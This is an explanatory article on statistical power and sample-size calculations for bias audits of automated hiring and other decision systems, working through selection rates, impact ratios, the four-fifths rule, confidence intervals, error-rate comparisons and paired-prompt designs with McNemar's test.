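# Statistical power and sample size in bias audits of automated decision systems

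## What a bias audit measures and what can go wrong by chance

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, such as whom to interview or whose loan to approve. A bias audit tests whether such a system treats groups of people differently. The auditor runs a set of cases through the system, or collects cases it has already handled, and compares the outcomes for different groups, such as women and men or applicants of different races. Some jurisdictions require these audits. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) bars employers from using hiring software whose last bias audit is more than a year old.

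A trial is one case and the one decision or score that the system returns for it. Every audit has a limited number of trials, and repeating it with other cases would give somewhat different figures. Chance can therefore make a difference appear between two groups or hide a real one. Both risks depend on the number of trials, and an auditor can calculate them.

### Where the trials come from

The two main sources of trials are records of real applicants whom the system has already assessed, which DCWP calls "historical data", and cases that the auditor constructs. The auditor typically constructs matched pairs by submitting the same résumé twice and changing only a group signal, such as the name. New York's "test data" category is broader than constructed cases and includes any data that did not come from an employer's use of the tool.

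A comparison of records measures the difference in outcome that real groups experienced, which combines the system's treatment of group membership with the effects of other differences between applicants, including their qualifications. Constructed cases isolate the effect of the signal. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes most such experiments as tests of "blindness", meaning whether the decision maker directly uses a sensitive attribute such as race. They probably understate discrimination, because the experimenter also holds constant things that correlate with race in real life, such as neighbourhood. A screening tool that marked down certain postcodes could treat two names identically and still turn away more Black applicants. For this reason among others, the chapter warns against treating a passed test as proof of fairness.

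An auditor with access to a system can construct as many cases as time and money allow, but the number of records depends on how many people applied, and very few of them may belong to small minorities.

### Selection rates and ways to compare them

*Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, by Raghavan and Kim, gives a small example that can illustrate all the basic measures. In it, 100 men and 100 women apply to Firm 1, which hires 30 of the men and 20 of the women.

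The selection rate is the share of a group's cases that receive the favourable decision, here 30% for men and 20% for women. The base rate is the selection rate of the comparison group, which is 30% for men. The disparity is the difference between the two selection rates, 10 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 20/30, or 0.67.

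Many systems return a score and leave the decision to someone else. To turn scores into a rate, the auditor has to choose a cut-off. DCWP uses the median score of the whole sample and counts the share of each group that scores above it. Two groups with different score distributions can pass at equal rates at one cut-off and at very unequal rates at another. Raghavan and Kim point out that a developer could pick a cut-off that equalises the rates while the underlying ranking still favours one group.

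The best-known benchmark for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted the rule as a general guide for enforcement, with exceptions allowed on both sides of 0.8 (EEOC, 1978). It was never a legal definition of discrimination. According to OPM, the federal personnel office, the Justice Department declared the underlying guidelines unlawful in June 2026. Firm 1's ratio of 0.67 is well below 0.8.

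One employer can have a smaller disparity than another but a worse ratio. Raghavan and Kim compare a very selective employer, which hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants, with an unselective one, which hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, although its disparity is only half a point. The unselective employer passes with 0.81 despite a disparity of 17 points. The result can also depend on whether the ratio compares selection rates or rejection rates. In an example from EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a bar on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, giving a ratio of 0.94, well above four-fifths, although the bar excludes Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often. An audit summary therefore needs to give the selection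 rates as well as the ratio.

### The same ratio, with different evidence behind it

Raghavan and Kim compare Firm 1 with a much smaller employer, Firm 2, which hires 3 of 10 male applicants and 2 of 10 female applicants. Its selection rates, disparity and impact ratio are the same as Firm 1's. But if Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men.

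Once Firm 2 decided to hire five people from a pool of ten men and ten women, it could not reach the four-fifths threshold. The most even split of five hires is three to two, which gives a ratio of two-thirds.

What separates the firms is sampling error, the gap between the rate in a particular sample and the rate that the same process would produce over an unlimited run of similar cases. The auditor wants to know the long-run rate and sees only the sample. The standard error gives the typical size of the gap. For a disparity between two separate groups it is

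√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials in each group. For Firm 1 this is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or 6.1 percentage points. For Firm 2, with a tenth of the applicants, it is 19.2 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so ten times as many applicants make the estimate only about three times as precise.

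The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 of 100 | 3 of 10 |
| Women hired | 20 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Disparity | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error | 6.1 points | 19.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −2 to 22 points | −28 to 48 points |

A negative disparity here means women do better. Firm 1's data are consistent with anything from a slight advantage for women to a 22-point disadvantage. Firm 2's interval is only approximate, because the formula works poorly with so few cases, but the data clearly rule out almost nothing.

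Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if analysts keep computing 95% confidence intervals in valid applications, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. The figure is easily misread as the probability that one particular interval does. It accounts only for chance, and it assumes sound sampling or randomisation and honest selection of results. If an auditor's constructed résumés look nothing like those of real applicants, adding more of them will make the estimate more precise without making it apply to real applicants.

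### False alarms and misses

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no disparity in the long run. The P value is the probability of a result at least as far from equality as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. The auditor chooses a significance level in advance, usually 5%, and reports a disparity when the P value is at or below it. This level is the rate of false alarms, or reports of a disparity where none exists, that the auditor is willing to accept.

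For Firm 1, the chi-squared test, a standard test for comparing two rates, gives a P value of about 0.10. This is above the cut-off, so even the larger firm's ten-point disparity is not statistically significant. For Firm 2, Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways to divide five hires among twenty applicants, gives a P value of 1, the highest possible, because no division is closer to equality than the actual one.

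The opposite error is a miss, in which the test fails to detect a real disparity. Power is the chance that a test detects a disparity of a stated size when it exists. Reinhart (2015), in *Statistical Power and Underpowered Statistics*, explains power with a coin. A fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads in 95% of runs of 100 flips, so a player might call a coin rigged when the count falls outside that range. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time will fall outside it only about half the time, so the power is 50%. With 1,000 flips, the range for a fair coin is 469 to 531 heads, and the same rigged coin, which should give about 600, almost always falls outside it. Researchers usually want power of at least 80%.

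Suppose Firm 1's long-run hiring rates are 30% for men and 20% for women. With samples of 100 men and 100 women, a chi-squared test at the 5% level would find a significant difference only about 37% of the time. The result would usually be non-significant, even though the firm hires men at 1.5 times the rate of women.

Power is always calculated for a disparity of a particular size. It is often more useful to calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest disparity that a design would detect with a given power. With 100 men and 100 women, a base rate of 30% and power of 80%, it is about 16 percentage points, so the firm would have to hire women at a rate of roughly 14%, less than half the men's rate, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the disparity. At Firm 2, no disparity against women is large enough to be detected with that power. Even if the firm hired men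 at a long-run rate of 30% and never hired a woman, Fisher's test would reach significance only when at least five of the ten men were hired, which has a probability of 15%.

The agencies said they preferred a rule of thumb because significance tests have low power. According to EEOC, a test on a small sample is likely to leave even a large real difference unconfirmed. The four-fifths rule detects more real differences but also raises more false alarms. If Firm 1's long-run hiring rates are 30% for men and 20% for women, women's impact ratio will fall below 0.8 in about 76% of samples, which is twice the power of the test. But if the firm hires both sexes at a rate of 25%, one sex or the other will still fall below 0.8 about 36% of the time, while the test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. The agencies dealt with this by exempting cases where the numbers are very small. If an employer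 hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, but moving a single job from a white to a Black applicant would make the Black rate higher. EEOC does not infer adverse impact from figures like these without other evidence.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. Raghavan and Kim note that with enough real-world data, a test will detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not deserve legal action, so a significant result may reflect the size of the dataset as much as the employer's conduct. Courts therefore tend to consider the size of a disparity as well as its statistical significance.

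### Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference"

The most common mistake with an underpowered test is to conclude that there is no disparity because the test did not find one. Reinhart gives an example from road safety. In the 1970s, as American states began to let drivers turn right at a red light, a consultant in Virginia compared accidents at 20 intersections before and after the change. There were 308 accidents before and 337 in a similar period after, and the consultant correctly reported that the increase was not statistically significant. The state's highway commissioner then wrote to the governor that "we can discern no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians". Other small studies also found no significant increase, and the practice spread across the country. Years later, studies with enough data showed that right-turn collisions had become about 20% more frequent,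 with 60% more pedestrians and twice as many cyclists struck.

According to Greenland and colleagues, a P value above 0.05 means only that zero is one of many effect sizes that the data do not contradict at that level. Unless the estimate is exactly zero, some other value fits the data better than zero does. Training in statistics does not reliably prevent misreadings of this general kind. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found misunderstandings in every group. Participants made fewer errors of some types with confidence intervals than with P values, but error rates remained high.

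An audit with thousands of trials is open to the same mistake. In one of the New York rule's worked examples, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 male applicants (48%) and 555 of 1,181 female applicants (47%). DCWP gives the women's impact ratio as 0.979, which looks like near-perfect parity. The disparity is 1 percentage point with a standard error of 2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points in women's favour to 5 points against them. At the unfavourable end, the tool would select about 58 fewer of the 1,181 women than it would at the men's rate.

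## How many trials it takes to detect a difference between two selection rates

In the New York example, the tool selected 48% of men and 47% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a long-run disparity of that size, an auditor would need about 39,000 men and 39,000 women, roughly 30 times as many applicants as in the example. The calculation depends only on the two selection rates, the significance level and the power.

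### Deriving the formula

Suppose an auditor runs n trials in each of two groups, whose long-run selection rates are p₁ and p₂. The trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the outcome of another. (Matched pairs break this assumption and need a different formula.)

Each trial ends in a yes or a no. With a selection rate of p, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. With n trials in each group, the earlier formula for the standard error becomes

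SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

At the 5% level, the test reports a disparity when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true disparity is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all samples will fall short of that threshold and half will pass it, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true disparity has to lie further out. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true disparity must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors:

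p₁ − p₂ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives the number of trials per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The tutorial *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the same formula for comparing any two averages, with the variance of each group in the square brackets. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) and some textbooks use a slightly different version, which applies the 1.96 to a variance based on the average of the two rates, because the rates are equal under the null hypothesis. For rates of 50% and 40%, that version gives 388 trials per group and the simpler one gives 385.

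The table applies the simpler formula to a base rate of 50%, using the unrounded multipliers.

| Selection rates | Disparity | Trials per group | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 385 | 770 |
| 50% and 45% | 5 points | 1,562 | 3,124 |
| 50% and 48% | 2 points | 9,803 | 19,606 |
| 50% and 49% | 1 point | 39,237 | 78,474 |

Detecting a disparity half as large with the same power takes about four times as many trials, because the standard error must also be half as large and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. Going from 10 points to 5 takes slightly more than four times as many, because the second rate also moves closer to 50%, where the variance is greatest.

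The other settings matter less. Raising the power from 80% to 90% adds about a third to the number of trials. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 1%, as an auditor who tests many groups might do, adds about half.

### What a fixed number of trials can detect

Often the budget or the available records fix the number of trials. Hickey and colleagues advise researchers in this position to turn the problem around and calculate the power they can attain. An auditor can also solve for the minimum detectable effect. Since the second group's rate is unknown before the audit, the usual shortcut is to give both groups the variance at the base rate p:

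minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 trials split equally between two groups, n is 500 in each group, and the minimum detectable effect at a base rate of 50% is 8.9 percentage points. The next table gives the same calculation for larger audits, along with the power to detect two smaller disparities.

| Total trials, split equally | Minimum detectable effect | Power against 50% and 45% | Power against 50% and 48% |
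|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9 points | 35% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 6.3 points | 61% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 4.0 points | 94% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 points | over 99% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 2.0 points | over 99% | 81% |

An audit of 1,000 trials has about a 10% chance of detecting a true 2-point disparity. It would also report a disparity 5% of the time if there were none, so its result is weak evidence of whether a 2-point disparity exists. Increasing the audit to 5,000 trials raises the power only to 29%, although that many trials are close to certain to detect a 5-point disparity.

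It is easy to confuse the number of trials per group with the total. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), an experiment on whether narratives sway AI models' approval decisions, gives two values for the minimum detectable effect of its full set of 14,618 trials: 2.2 points in the text and 1.6 points in a figure caption. The formula gives 2.2 if two conditions share the 14,618 trials and 1.6 if each condition has that many. Dividing the data into smaller groups raises the minimum detectable effect. For a single condition, which had 20 replicates, it was more than 40 points.

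### How the base rate changes the answer

A fixed difference in percentage points is easiest to detect when the selection rate is close to 0% or 100%, but detecting a fixed ratio between two rates takes very large samples when the outcome is rare. Common advice about base rates can seem contradictory if it doesn't specify which measure it applies to.

| Base rate | Trials per group to detect a 1-point disparity | Disparity at an impact ratio of 0.8 | Trials per group to detect that ratio |
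|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 2,300 | 0.4 points | about 17,300 |
| 10% | about 13,500 | 2 points | 3,210 |
| 50% | about 39,200 | 10 points | 385 |
| 90% | about 14,700 | 18 points | 71 |

When the disparity is a fixed number of percentage points, the base rate affects the required number of trials only through the variance. The variance is small when the base rate is near 0% or 100%, so detecting a 1-point disparity takes about 17 times as many trials at a base rate of 50% as at 2%.

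When the impact ratio is fixed at 0.8, the disparity is a fifth of the base rate, so it shrinks as the base rate falls. The variance also shrinks, roughly in proportion to the base rate, but the formula divides it by the square of the disparity, so the required number of trials rises. For this ratio, the formula simplifies to about 353/p − 322 trials per group, where p is the base rate. At low base rates, halving p therefore roughly doubles the number of trials.

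Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. The Danish registry study *Incidences of obstetric outcomes and sample size calculations* calculated how large a trial must be to detect a treatment that halves the risk of three outcomes. With 80% power and equal groups, the trial would need 818 deliveries for emergency caesarean section, which occurred in 10.6% of deliveries. It would need 16,254 for a low Apgar score, a sign of poor health at birth (0.58%), and 195,036 for neonatal death (0.05%). If the treatment cut the risk by only a quarter, the totals rose more than fourfold, to 916,518 for neonatal death. Halving the difference in risk roughly quadruples the total, and the weaker treatment also leaves more cases, and so more variance, in the treated group.

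An auditor therefore has to decide, when planning an audit, whether the disparity is likely to stay constant in percentage points or as a ratio when the base rate changes. *The fallacy of enrolling only high-risk subjects in cancer prevention trials* (Baker, Kramer and Corle, 2004) shows how a wrong assumption can reduce power. Its example is a hypothetical trial with 2,000 people in each arm, in which treatment reduces the risk of cancer from 2% to 1% and the power is 74%. Recruiting people whose risk is 4% raises the power to 96% if treatment halves that risk too, but lowers it to 41% if treatment instead removes one percentage point, leaving a risk of 3%. In data from a real trial of the drug tamoxifen, a constant ratio and a constant difference were both plausible across groups defined by age and family history.

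An auditor who constructs cases faces a similar choice, because stronger or weaker résumés raise or lower the base rate. With a system that produces scores, there is a third possibility, in which the disparity is constant neither in percentage points nor as a ratio. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, and the system deducts a tenth of a standard deviation from every applicant in one group. If the cut-off passes 50% of the other group, it passes 46% of this one, and the formula gives about 2,500 trials per group. The number rises to about 4,800 if the cut-off passes 10% of the other group, and to about 14,400 if it passes 2%. In this case borderline applicants are the most informative, since a small deduction seldom changes the outcome for someone far above or below the cut-off.

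The formula gives the same answer whether the auditor counts selections or rejections, because neither the variance nor the size of the disparity changes. Ratios do depend on which outcome is counted, as in the example of the bar on applicants with arrest records. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, calculated how many patients are needed to show that a medical model performs about equally well for two groups, meaning that the ratio of their rates lies between 0.80 and 1.25. If the model correctly flags 75% of the patients who have a condition, comparing those success rates requires about 1,200 patients, while comparing the 25% failure rates requires about 11,100. The model and its predictions are the same in both cases, but a ratio of 0.80 allows a gap of 15 points from a rate of 75% and only 5 points from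 a rate of 25%. A margin a third as wide requires about nine times as many patients.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The derivation assumes that the observed disparity follows a normal distribution. This is approximately true with many trials, but can be badly wrong with few selections or few rejections. Rules of thumb are therefore based on the number of each outcome as well as the number of trials. A statistics textbook published by Macmillan recommends the standard test when each group has at least five successes and five failures, and the standard confidence interval when each has at least ten. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the normal approximation only if each group has at least 30 selections and 30 rejections, and otherwise switches to a Bayesian calculation.

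A group with 500 trials and a selection rate of 2% has about ten selections, which meets the textbook's minimum but not Ferrara and colleagues'. The sample size the formula gives is often large enough to avoid this problem. At a base rate of 2% and an impact ratio of 0.8, 17,300 trials per group would produce about 280 selections even in the group selected less often. The formula is least reliable when the sample size it gives is smallest. For rates of 90% and 72%, it gives 71 trials per group, which would produce only about seven rejections in the group with the 90% rate.

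Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the error by simulation. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) They generated thousands of artificial test results from known success rates and counted how often the standard 95% interval contained the true rate. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The interval has zero width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a system selects none of 20 applicants, for example, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 applicants are too few to show that the system never selects anyone. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to 16%.

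Exact tests such as Fisher's avoid the approximation. However, the actual rate of false alarms in Fisher's test is often well below the chosen 5%, which lowers its power. To distinguish a selection rate of 3% from one of 20% with 80% power, Fisher's test needs 60 trials per group, while the approximate formula gives 52. Unconditional exact tests, which do not treat the total number of selections as fixed in advance, also need 52 and still keep the rate of false alarms at or below 5%. They were once slow to compute, but this is no longer an obstacle. The free program G*Power includes both kinds of exact test, according to *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software*.

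For comparing two small groups, Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method that takes a few lines of code. It first assumes that every selection rate is equally likely, then updates this with each group's results. It then draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates and takes the middle 95% of the differences between them as its interval. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with very few trials. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands of trials, but decline to name a number at which it becomes safe.

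If a group is too small, no statistical test can produce significant evidence that a system disadvantages it. Ferrara and colleagues calculated the smallest group for which such evidence is possible. For a system that rejects 90% of the whole population, the minimum is 35 people, all of whom must be rejected. If the group faced the same 90% rejection rate as everyone else, the chance that all 35 would be rejected is about 2.5%, which is the share of the 5% significance level that a two-sided test reserves for each direction. With 34 people, the chance that all would be rejected is still too high for the result to count as evidence. Systems that reject most people are common in hiring, and they can reject every member of a small enough group without producing a significant result.

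### Tolerances and unequal groups

The basic formula treats any disparity above zero as worth detecting and gives both groups the same number of trials. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, relax both conditions. Their formula for the total number of trials is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²/w + σ₂²/(1 − w)] / (τ − U)²

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of a single trial in each group, w is the share of trials in the first group, τ is the disparity the auditor expects, and U is the tolerance, the largest disparity the auditor will accept. With groups of equal size and a tolerance of zero, the formula reduces to twice the number per group from the basic formula.

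A tolerance U increases the number of trials an audit needs, because the auditor has to show that the disparity exceeds U, not just zero. For selection rates of 50% and 45%, a tolerance of 3 points leaves only 2 points to detect, so the number of trials per group rises from 1,562 to about 9,760. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the disparity that existed before the system came into use, such as the one under current medical practice.

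They also fix the number of trials in advance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) instead tests against a tolerance as results arrive, which suits an outside auditor who can submit only a limited number of queries.

The tutorial states a one-sided hypothesis but uses the formula for a two-sided test. Under the hypothesis, the auditor looks only for a disparity above the tolerance, in a direction chosen beforehand. A one-sided test at the 5% level uses a critical value of 1.645, but the formula uses 1.96. The resulting test has a false-alarm rate of 2.5% instead of 5% and needs about 27% more trials than a one-sided test at the 5% level. The value 1.96 is right for an auditor who wants to detect a disparity in either direction.

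The best split gives each group trials in proportion to its standard deviation, so the first group's share is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂). Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. For selection rates, it seldom differs much from an equal split. With rates of 90% and 72%, the second group should receive about 60% of the trials, which lowers the total from 142 to about 136. With rates of 50% and 40%, the reduction is negligible. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) objects that an auditor who already knew the standard deviations could calculate the selection rates from them and would not need the audit. Singh and colleagues address this by estimating the standard deviations from earlier audits or a small pilot study. An auditor who constructs cases therefore loses almost nothing by dividing them equally between the groups.

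A very uneven split between the groups increases the number of trials needed. If both groups have similar variances, an 80/20 split takes 56% more trials than an equal one, and a 90/10 split takes 2.8 times as many. Calculations by Watson and colleagues show the same pattern. Their test needs about 900 patients in total when the disadvantaged group makes up half of them, 1,200 when it makes up a quarter, and 2,600 when it makes up a tenth. An audit of records usually has to use whatever split the records contain. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes setting a minimum sample size for each group, so that a model's owner cannot weaken an audit by changing the proportions in the data.

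### When the audit compares error rates

Audits that test whether a system makes mistakes more often for one group than for another usually need more data. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared its results for white and Black people and calculated the total number of trials needed to detect each disparity they found, assuming optimal allocation and no tolerance.

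| Measure | Disparity | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share predicted to have a high income) | 9 points | 855 |
| True positive rate (share of high earners whom the model identifies) | 11 points | 1,379 |
| True negative rate (share of lower earners whom it identifies) | 3 points | 6,540 |
| Positive predictive value (share of "high" predictions that are correct) | 6 points | 4,364 |
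| Negative predictive value (share of "low" predictions that are correct) | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

Detecting the disparity in true positive rates takes 1.6 times as many trials as detecting the disparity in selection rates, although the disparity in true positive rates is larger. Everyone in the sample counts towards the selection rate, but only the high earners count towards the true positive rate, so each person sampled contributes less information about it on average.

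The sample size in the last row follows from the size of the disparity. To detect a difference of 0.3 points, an auditor would need about 22 times the 38,869 people in the dataset, and probably no one would want to detect a difference that small. Singh and colleagues used the disparity they had observed, and they warn that the figures only illustrate the formulas. For a real audit, a better starting point is the smallest disparity that would matter to the people affected. In medicine, Hickey and colleagues call this the minimal clinically relevant difference and say that a statistician cannot supply it.

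Comparing true positive rates takes more patients when the condition is rare. In Watson and colleagues' calculations, it takes about 600 patients if half of them have the condition, 3,100 if a tenth do, and 30,700 if one in a hundred does. Simulations in *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, put the power to detect a 5-point difference in error rates at 26% with 2,000 patients per group, 73% with 8,000, and 88% with 12,000. By comparison, the basic formula for selection rates requires at most about 1,570 people per group to detect a 5-point difference with 80% power. *KAISEN* therefore calculates the minimum detectable effect from the number of patients in the smallest group who have the condition, rather than from the total size of the dataset.

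### An earlier approach with fewer assumptions

Before Singh and colleagues' tutorial, *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) proposed a method that uses Bernstein's inequality instead of the normal approximation. The inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its long-run value, given only the variance and range of the data. It holds for any sample size and any distribution within that range.

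Ethayarajh applied the method to a hypothetical language system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The system is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes, such as those in which a nurse is "she". To get a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, an auditor would need 11,903 examples, split equally between stereotypical and other sentences. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose, has 3,160, enough to support a claim of bias only if the observed difference is at least 9.75 percentage points. Ethayarajh concluded that existing datasets were too small to identify any but the most egregious biases.

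That conclusion depends heavily on the method. Under the normal approximation, an observed difference of 5 points becomes significant with about 1,540 examples in total, even in the worst case of accuracy near 50%. WinoBias could then support claims about differences of 3.5 points or more. Ethayarajh's figure of 11,903 is higher partly because it assumes four times the maximum variance possible when comparing yes-or-no outcomes in two equal groups. Most of the remaining factor of about two comes from guaranteeing the result for every distribution. In a test on another dataset, where the true differences were known, the 95% intervals always contained the true difference, even with as few as 100 examples. The intervals were therefore wider than 95% coverage requires, though Ethayarajh presents this result as support for the method.

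The figures 1,540 and 11,903 are the sample sizes at which an observed difference of 5 points would count as significant, but neither allows for power. If the true difference is 5 points, the observed difference will be smaller, and so not significant, about half the time. Under the normal approximation, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 3,120 examples, almost exactly the size of WinoBias.

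### Using the required sample size to measure bias

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use the calculation to measure bias. They take a system's error rates for two groups as given and ask how many trials per group, N, a test would need to detect the difference between them. A smaller N means a larger bias. They describe N as how much an algorithm can be used before its bias becomes statistically detectable.

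They calculate N with a formula that first transforms each rate by taking the arcsine of its square root, which makes the variance nearly the same at every rate:

N = ½ × [ (z_α + z_β) / (arcsin√ε₁ − arcsin√ε₂) ]²

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates, and z_α and z_β play the roles of 1.96 and 0.84. Their examples, which use 90% power and a critical value of 1.645, show the same interaction between the base rate and the size of the effect:

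| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 319 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2 | 213 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 points | undefined | 42 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 points | 2 | 88 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 2 | 463 |

Changing the significance level or power multiplies every N by the same constant, so it does not affect the ranking of systems. This ranking can differ from rankings by difference or ratio. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared five face recognition algorithms using published results. On Asian faces, one algorithm recognised 65% of women and 80% of men. It had the largest difference of the five but the smallest ratio of error rates, and it ranked second best by N. Another recognised 90% of women and 97% of men, and ranked best by difference, fourth by ratio and best by N.

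N stays meaningful as error rates approach zero, where the ratio between them can vary widely. If one group's error rate is 0.01% and the other's is 0.03%, the ratio is 3, but few people in either group are affected, and N is large. Approximate formulas are also least accurate at very low rates. For error rates of 0% and 10%, Fisher's exact test at the same settings would need 78 trials per group, compared with 42 from the approximate formula.

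The measure depends on an arbitrary choice of statistical test, as Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge, and it assumes groups of equal size. It also treats the estimated error rates as exact, although small sampling errors can change N greatly because N depends on the inverse square of the difference. One of the algorithms had recognition rates of 93.44% for Black women and 93.78% for Black men, which gives an N of 88,612. If the true difference were twice as large, or 0.68 percentage points, N would fall to about a quarter of that.

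A more basic objection is that detectability does not measure harm. Error rates of 20% and 30% differ by ten mistakes per hundred people, as do rates of 0% and 10%, but N is more than seven times larger for the first pair. *KAISEN* avoids this confusion by using a related figure that it does not present as a measure of bias. This figure is the ratio of the observed disparity to the minimum detectable effect, and it predicted which comparisons would reach significance far better than the disparity alone. The square of the ratio is roughly the number of trials an auditor has, divided by the number needed to detect a disparity of the observed size with the chosen power.

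## Paired and repeated prompts, and how many trials they are worth

The sample sizes so far assume independent trials. Auditors who construct their own cases usually break this assumption, which can reduce or increase the number of trials needed. Submitting the same résumé under two names makes the two outcomes similar, which removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. Submitting the same prompt 50 times also produces similar outcomes, so each repeat adds less information than a new résumé would.

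### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor submits 500 résumés to a screening tool, each once under a white-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding name, with these results:

| | Selected under the Black name | Rejected under the Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Selected under the white name | 230 | 35 |
| Rejected under the white name | 15 | 220 |

The tool selects 265 résumés (53%) under the white names and 245 (49%) under the Black names, a disparity of 4 percentage points. In 450 of the 500 pairs, both versions get the same decision, so these pairs add nothing to the disparity. In the other 50, the discordant pairs, the tool selects only the white-named version 35 times and only the Black-named version 15 times, which gives the disparity of (35 − 15)/500, or 4%. The discordance rate is 50/500, or 10%.

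McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If the name has no effect on the selection rate, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either name, so the split should resemble 50 flips of a fair coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, here (35 − 15)²/50 = 8. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and 8 gives a P value of 0.005. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 265 of 500 with 245 of 500 would get a P value of 0.21 and miss the disparity.

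When there are few discordant pairs, an exact version of the test calculates the P value directly from coin-flip probabilities. It needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because five that all favour the same name give a two-sided P value of 0.06, and six give 0.03.

The sample size follows from the same reasoning as before. Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the comparison. If the long-run disparity is δ and the discordance rate is ψ, the average contribution is δ and the variance of a single contribution is ψ − δ². When δ is small, δ² is negligible and the standard error with n pairs is about √(ψ/n). Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors gives

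n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ψ/δ²

| Discordance rate | Pairs needed to detect a 1-point disparity | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 10% | about 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 20% | about 15,700 | 31,400 |

Two independent groups at a base rate of 50% would need about 78,500 trials. This design is in effect a paired one with a discordance rate of 50%, because two unrelated decisions that are each "yes" half the time disagree half the time. In general, unrelated decisions with a base rate of p disagree at a rate of 2p(1 − p), and pairing divides the number of trials by the ratio of this rate to the actual discordance rate. If the actual discordance rate is 10%, pairing reduces the number of trials fivefold at a base rate of 50%, but saves less than half of them at a base rate of 10%, where unrelated decisions disagree only 18% of the time.

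The discordance rate cannot be smaller than the disparity. Even if every flip went against the same group, an auditor would need about 785 pairs to detect a 1-point disparity and could expect about eight flips among them.

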